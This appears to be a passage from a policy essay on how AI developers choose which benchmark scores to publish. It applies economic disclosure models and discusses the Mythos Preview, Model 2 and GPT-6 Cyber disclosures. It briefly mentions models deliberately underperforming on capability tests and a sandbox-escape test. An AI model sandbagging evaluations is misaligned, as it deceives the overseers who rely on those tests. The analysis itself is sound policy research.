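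Limited space can explain why a company left out a benchmark, but not why it left out the settings or number of attempts for the benchmarks it reported, since these details could go in a footnote or a linked file.

### Remedies and how widely developers use them

A fixed list of benchmarks would stop developers from choosing new tests for each launch. Artificial Analysis and Epoch come closest to this, since each applies a single index to every company's models. But developers may train for a list they know in advance, and the best models soon saturate some of the tests. Artificial Analysis tries to prevent memorisation by keeping more of its questions secret. When it changes the list, it could reduce confusion by publishing each model's scores on both the old and new versions for a while.

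STREAM specifies what a developer should report about each test but leaves the choice of tests open. None of the three cards that Reed and colleagues examined would have fully met it. Evaluation Cards, which is both a study and a public website, requires less of developers because it collects existing results automatically and displays what is missing. Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades, and they are working to integrate the system with Hugging Face, where many people look for models.

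Developers could also state in advance which benchmarks they will run, how many variants they will test and which result they will publish. Medical researchers do this when they register a trial before it starts. The practice barely exists for AI benchmarks. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a registration, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. A developer that didn't want competitors to see its plans could deposit them with an outside evaluator until the launch. Stating plans in advance would help most with best-of-ten reporting, because readers can correct for the number of variants only if they know it.

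Third-party testing is by far the most common of the remedies. ARC Prize, Epoch, Artificial Analysis and government institutes all test models from several companies, and ARC Prize has said it will publish the results from both its harnesses side by side. Third-party testing prevents a developer from choosing the luckiest run, provided the tester publishes every run or decides beforehand which one counts, but the developer can still quote only the results it likes. Testers also need the released version of the model, as the Llama 4 case showed.

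Chen's much easier proposal is that a company explain what changed in the assessment whenever it revises a published score. OpenAI could have added a dated note under the Astra table stating that Fable 5.1's mathematics score had gone from 87.8% to 78%, and whether the new figure came from a different run, harness or source. Instead, Forlini had to reconstruct the changes from archived copies of the page.

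## How limits on release change what developers publish

A developer that only wants to sell its model gains from a high score. If a high score can also delay or block the release, the developer has to weigh the extra sales against the risk of restriction. Economists have studied a similar choice since the early 1980s, in which a company decides what to tell buyers and investors who know less than it does.

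### Why sellers usually disclose

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, nearly all of them will. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, concluded that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, works through an example with firms of unknown value. With AI models whose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, the steps are:

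1. If no developer publishes a score, buyers value every model at the average, 50.
2. Developers with models above 50 then publish, because buyers are undervaluing them.
3. Buyers realise that the silent models are all below 50 and value them at 25, so developers between 25 and 50 publish too.
4. The value of a silent model falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until practically everyone has published.

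The argument assumes that published scores are true, that publishing is free, and that buyers know every developer has a score. These assumptions fit AI benchmarks poorly because tests cost money, developers can often choose among several true scores, and buyers may not know whether a developer has run a test.

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. As Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises his result, a manager then publishes only information above a certain quality and withholds the rest. The cost might be the expense of proving the result or the value of what competitors learn from it. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition for the lowest quality, T, that a company publishes when disclosure costs c:

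T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

The left side is what the company at the threshold keeps after paying to publish. The right side is the average quality of the silent companies, which is what buyers will pay for a silent one. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average below T is T/2. At a cost of 20:

T − 20 = T/2, so T = 40

Developers with models below 40 don't publish, and buyers value those models at 20. A developer with a model at exactly 40 gets 20 whether or not it publishes. In this example the threshold is always twice the cost of publishing, so nobody publishes if the cost is 50 or more.

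Smith's lecture also covers a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, in which publishing is free but some companies have nothing to publish and can't prove it. If a share p of developers never ran the test, the threshold satisfies:

p × (T − 50) + (1 − p) × T² / 200 = 0

When 20% of developers are untested, tested developers with scores below about 31 don't publish them, because buyers can't tell developers who withhold scores from untested ones. The threshold rises to about 41 when half are untested.

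### Why the strongest may also stay silent

In both of these models, sellers always disclose the quality of the best products. That changes if a high score can bring a penalty. Suppose publishing still costs 20, and the authorities delay every model with a published score of 80 or more, and no others. A delay costs the developer another 60.

A developer with a perfect score would keep just 20 after publishing (100 − 20 − 60). If buyers value silent models at more than that, everyone from 80 upwards stays silent. So does everyone below some threshold T. The value of a silent model, S, is the average of the two groups:

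S = (T × T/2 + 20 × 90) / (T + 20), with T = S + 20

This gives S ≈ 46 and T ≈ 66. Only developers between 66 and 80 publish.

| Quality of the model | Developer keeps if it publishes | Developer gets if it stays silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 46 | Silent |
| 50 | 30 | 46 | Silent |
| 70 | 50 | 46 | Publish |
| 90 | 10 | 46 | Silent |

The penalty also helps developers of weak models. Buyers who see no score may be looking at a very strong model, so they pay more for a model without a published score than they would if there were no penalty. The developer of a mediocre model that scores 50, who would otherwise have published, can now benefit from withholding the score. Smith credits a more general version to Alfred Wagenhofer, who in 1990 studied companies that someone else is more likely to harm after good news. In some equilibria, those companies disclose only moderate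 results.

In other fields, the best performers sometimes don't disclose their ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites one study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, and another in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. Silence therefore needn't mean poor quality. But restaurants aren't closed for scoring too well on hygiene, so these examples don't show that fear of a penalty causes silence.

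A large AI company is also unlikely to publish no scores at all, because its customers expect a table of them. It can publish a lower score instead. In practice, managers disclose bad news more often than these disclosure models predict. Smith suggests they may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if they keep quiet.

### Incentives under four rules

The direction in which a developer would like to move its scores depends on who uses them to decide about release, and how.

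An absolute capability threshold gives developers an incentive to score low. Suppose stricter release limits apply to models that score 50 or more. A model scores 55 when testers elicit its full ability and 48 when they give it few attempts, basic tools and a small token budget. The developer could honestly report either score, but it can avoid the stricter limits only by relying on the 48. A determined user will eventually get the higher level of performance.

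If light testing lowers scores by 7 points, it changes the outcome only for models that would score between 50 and 57 under full testing. A model at 80 would still be above the threshold of 50, and a model at 30 is already below it. The incentive to test lightly is therefore strongest near the threshold, which is also where an accurate test matters most. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) mentions the possibility of training a system to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. This would be deliberate, whereas a developer can test lightly just because it is in a hurry.

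A comparison with rivals gives the developer a second way to influence the result, because it can also choose a high score for the rival's model. Suppose a developer may release its model only if it leads the rival's by no more than 3 points. The rival's model scores 50 in the developer's own thorough test and 53 in the rival's launch post. If the developer uses the launch post's score, it can release a model that scores up to 56 instead of 53.

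| Scores used | New model | Rival | Lead | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests of both | 55 | 50 | +5 | No |
| Thorough test, and the rival's advertised score | 55 | 53 | +2 | Yes |
| Light test, and a thorough test of the rival | 48 | 50 | −2 | Yes |
| Light test, and the rival's advertised score | 48 | 53 | −5 | Yes |

When a model can be released because it is no more capable than a reference model, the leading company has a reason to publish less, since every high score it advertises makes the next company's release easier to justify. If the reference is the developer's own withheld model, the developer has a reason to report that model as strong, so that its next model looks safely weaker.

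If officials rely on their own results from a classified test, such as the one the June 2026 executive order requires, a developer can advertise its highest scores without hurting its chances of being allowed to release the model. The developer's incentive is then to make the model look weak in the version and settings it gives the government. Keeping the threshold secret makes this somewhat harder, because a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't easily aim just below it. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet the classified threshold.

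However, the order lets developers ask about models that are still in training, and repeated questions could weaken the test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that if providers know how often a test wrongly passes a model, they have an incentive to submit many borderline or bad ones. If a test wrongly clears 5% of dangerous models and a developer submits 20 versions, the chance that at least one gets through, assuming independent errors, is:

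1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

Officials could prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or judging all versions together, but outsiders wouldn't know if they had. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Public scores may also keep some influence, since an impressive one could prompt officials to ask for a model that its developer had not submitted.

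Mandatory publication prevents developers from withholding results, at least in principle, but it also gives them a reason not to run the tests most likely to alarm people. The rule therefore has to specify which tests developers must run and how much effort they must put into them. If a high score still delays release, developers have as much incentive as before to test lightly.

Some developers may also break the rule. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms weigh the costs and benefits of complying, even when they face penalties. Suppose that hiding a result saves a developer $50 million, the penalty is $200 million and the chance of detection is 20%. The expected penalty is $40 million, so a developer that considered only these amounts would hide the result unless the chance of detection rose above 25%. According to the theory in *Proprietary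 and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, compulsory reports can also affect voluntary ones, so a regulator would need to check whether a new duty led developers to drop details they used to volunteer.

### When a developer wants to look strong

A developer that has decided to withhold its model no longer has any of these reasons to report a low score. It is no longer seeking permission to release the model, so a high score can't lead to a refusal. It also earns little or nothing from selling the model, so publishing scores is one of the few ways it can use the model to impress investors, recruits and governments. High scores also support the decision to withhold the model, because a company that calls its model too dangerous for the public would look foolish if the scores were ordinary.

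Readers can do little to check the benchmark scores of a model the public cannot use. When a model is public, thousands of users soon find out where the scores published at launch overstated its abilities. Anthropic acknowledged this difference in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, noting that because the public could not use the model, documents like the card "occupy a much greater fraction of the available information" than usual.

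Commercial motives may matter more as companies seek money from the stock market. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that he thought many views on AI safety were sincere, but pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic spend huge sums while cheaper competitors threaten their position. He was discussing safety warnings in general and offered no evidence that either company had adjusted a benchmark score.

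Anthropic didn't fully control the start of the publicity about Mythos. A data leak revealed the model's existence on 26 March 2026, twelve days before the system card came out. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company then confirmed early customers were testing a model more capable than any it had released. After that, Anthropic would have found it difficult to say nothing about the model's abilities.

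### The Mythos Preview scores

R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) counted 18 comparisons in the Mythos card and found Mythos ahead in 17, by a median of 13.1 points. The exception was MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, where Mythos scored 92.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a published range of 92.6% to 93.6%. Anthropic tested Mythos itself and mostly took the competitors' scores from their developers' reports or leaderboards.

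In seven of the rows counted, the only other model is Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, as the fuller table from R&D World shows. Without those rows, Mythos leads in 10 of 11, and its median lead over the best model from another company is 12.5 points. The missing comparisons therefore make little difference to the overall result. Some wins are very small. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, Mythos scored 94.5% and Gemini 94.3%, a difference of less than one question.

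In the card's main summary table, 12 of the 28 cells for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are empty. Most are probably empty only because Anthropic found no published score. GPT-5.4, for instance, may have no score on SWE-bench Verified because OpenAI had published its criticism of that test less than two months earlier. Four of the empty cells are for CharXiv Reasoning, which tests models with questions about scientific charts. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports running Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro on a small part of this test to check for memorised answers. It could presumably have run the competing models on the rest, at some expense.

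Anthropic made other choices that counted against Mythos. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Anthropic measured GPT-5.4 at 68.3% but printed OpenAI's own figure of 75.1%, with a note that OpenAI had used a specialised harness. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because it had found many of the images in its training data and couldn't tell how much they had helped. It also warned that two of the three models grading Mythos's mathematics olympiad answers were Claude models and might favour Mythos.

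The most important missing comparison with competitors is in cybersecurity, the main reason Anthropic gave for withholding Mythos. On its three hacking tests, Cybench, CyberGym and the Firefox exploit test, Anthropic compared Mythos only with other Claude models. The results show that Mythos was a large advance for Anthropic, but not whether a competitor already sold something similar. The UK's AISI later filled part of this gap when it found GPT-5.5 about level with Mythos on expert hacking tasks. A marginal-risk argument for withholding Mythos would have needed such a comparison from the start.

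Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, identified two further omissions, according to R&D World. Anthropic did not report a false-positive rate on any cyber benchmark, and it did not compare Mythos with static analysis tools, established programs that look for flaws in code without running it. Both pieces of information would help a buyer. Suppose one tool flags 1,000 possible flaws, of which 100 are real, and another flags 120, of which 80 are real. If each report takes two hours to check, finding each real flaw takes 20 hours with the first tool and three with the second. A reader who saw only the number of real flaws each tool found would prefer the first.

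False positives matter less for the Firefox test, because the model gets full marks only if its exploit runs. Anthropic reported the test's other limits. The test environment lacked the browser's sandbox, which normally contains an attack, and almost every successful run used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws and tested again, Mythos still outperformed the other Claude models. The card also includes failures in outside tests, which a company that wanted only to impress readers could have left out. Mythos could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control network, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox.

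### Model 2 and GPT-6 Cyber

Anthropic publicised its next unreleased model much less. It disclosed Model 2 in a 186-page risk report published on 14 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company's rules require these reports, so the disclosure wasn't purely a choice about publicity.

The report included results from a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had found Mythos 5 modestly better at writing exploits, so the test can't be used as a general ranking.

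Anthropic was less open about its reasons. It told Axios that Model 2 was exploratory, which doesn't explain why it never meant to release a model that its staff used so heavily. thezvi suggested that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. The score would mean something different in each case. A specialised model might do well on this test and poorly elsewhere, while a model withheld as dangerous might be strong at everything.

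The report also covered events only up to 15 July, so its information was a month old when it was published. It disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not covered a large body of contractors' conversations. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered this the most serious item in the report, and a company that wanted above all to look good would hardly have included it.

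OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 looked like a product launch. The model went first to a limited number of customers who use AI to find weaknesses in systems by attacking them with the owners' permission. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited internal benchmarks showing better discovery of flaws, better repairs and closer adherence to the limits of an assignment. The comparisons in the article are with OpenAI's own models. The company called GPT-6 Cyber a major step up from GPT-5.6 Cyber and said it beat GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra did not refuse. Refusals therefore don't explain the difference, though Astra may have been better on some tasks.

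OpenAI also reported that its technology had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system), and a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. It said the software's owners had received reports of all the flaws and that patches were in place. Outsiders can check counts like these more easily than a private benchmark score, since the maintainers of Firefox and Linux know which reports they received. But a weaker model with ten times the computing budget might have matched these counts, so they don't measure how strong the model is unless readers also know how many attempts it made, what they cost, how much human help it had and how many false reports it produced.

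### Whether limits on release explain these choices

The three cases don't show why companies published what they did. Anthropic may have given Mythos a long table to attract attention, to warn people, or because it writes such a table for every major model. Anthropic also withheld Model 2 but published no similar table for it, so withholding a model doesn't always lead a company to show it off. But Model 2 had no partner programme to promote, and Anthropic may have had more to lose by telling competitors about it. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Cyber with its own models, but companies also do that with models they sell to everyone.

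No published study appears to have measured how limits on release change the scores developers report. The closest formal work is *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models the decision to release a model rather than the decision to publish its scores. It describes a game between attackers and defenders, in which a panel of AI judges sets each side's abilities using benchmark evidence about real models. In the game, public release leads to a race in which each side improves only to keep up with the other, while a temporary lead for defenders makes society better off. If developers adjust their published scores to suit a release rule, the benchmark evidence used in this kind of game becomes less reliable.

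*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of AI developers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The restrictions of 2026 can't have caused this fall, because they came later. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle, and the index suggested that large companies try to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found technical categories in over 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Developers were already disclosing more about technical details than about safety before anyone withheld Mythos.

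### Outside testing

If outside testers elicit a model's full ability, its developer gains nothing by testing lightly. In the earlier example, they would find the score of 55, and the developer's 48 would no longer be decisive. Outside testers can also check scores that look too high, which matters more when a model is withheld.

But outside testers usually have less time than the developer, so their results can also be too low. Before the release of Mythos Preview, one group gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem. Mythos rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The experiments were slow, and the testers could run only a few, so Anthropic described the results as a lower bound on what Mythos could do. A model may also underperform on purpose, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes preventing this as an unsolved research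 problem.

The developer often controls how readers learn about the results of external testing. For example, the opening summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that METR's external testing was consistent with the company's own assessment. That is reassuring, but readers would learn more from METR's scores and methods.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends a larger role for independent assessors in the classified US test. It objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party to catch errors. It proposes using research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Because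 the centres would not be independent of the government, they could catch technical mistakes more easily than political favouritism. Adding them would also take time and money.

### Duties to report on internal models

The law can require a company to report on models it never sells. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under such a law, a company with a model like Model 2 can't avoid all reporting by using the model only internally. But the summary needn't include benchmark scores, and sending it to an agency doesn't publish it. New York's RAISE Act also places safety and reporting duties on large developers.

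According to Tom's Hardware, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties mainly apply to models on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may not be covered, at least until the company sells it or a product that depends on it.

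None of these duties removes the incentive to test lightly. A developer that has to report its assessment can still decide how thorough the assessment is, unless the law sets a standard and someone checks the work. The laws do make it harder for developers to stay silent, because a regulator that knows a company has an advanced internal model can ask for results. This brings the situation closer to what Grossman and Milgrom described.

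### Sharing results confidentially

A developer may have good reasons not to publish a result. A detailed account of a developer's hacking tests could help criminals, and one of its training methods could help competitors. In the Mythos card, Anthropic argued that human research, rather than help from AI, had caused the model's unusually large improvement. It said its interviews with the researchers were the most direct evidence for this, but also what it was least able to substantiate publicly, because the advances were sensitive. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail.

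METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report. For the review, Anthropic privately shared an internal review, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, and questions from a staff survey. METR could also draw on its own measurements of Claude models. The public received METR's opinion of the evidence Anthropic shared, but not the evidence itself.

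In terms of Verrecchia's model, confidential sharing lowers the cost of disclosure. If it cut the cost from 20 to 5, the threshold for disclosing would fall from 40 to 10, and most of the silent developers would disclose. This works when the cost comes from competitors or criminals learning too much. It doesn't help with the threat of a ban if the recipient is the authority that can impose one, because a developer who fears a delay has as much reason to hide a high score from officials in private as in public. Sharing with an independent reviewer avoids that problem only if the reviewer doesn't pass the score on, and then the people deciding about the release may never see it.
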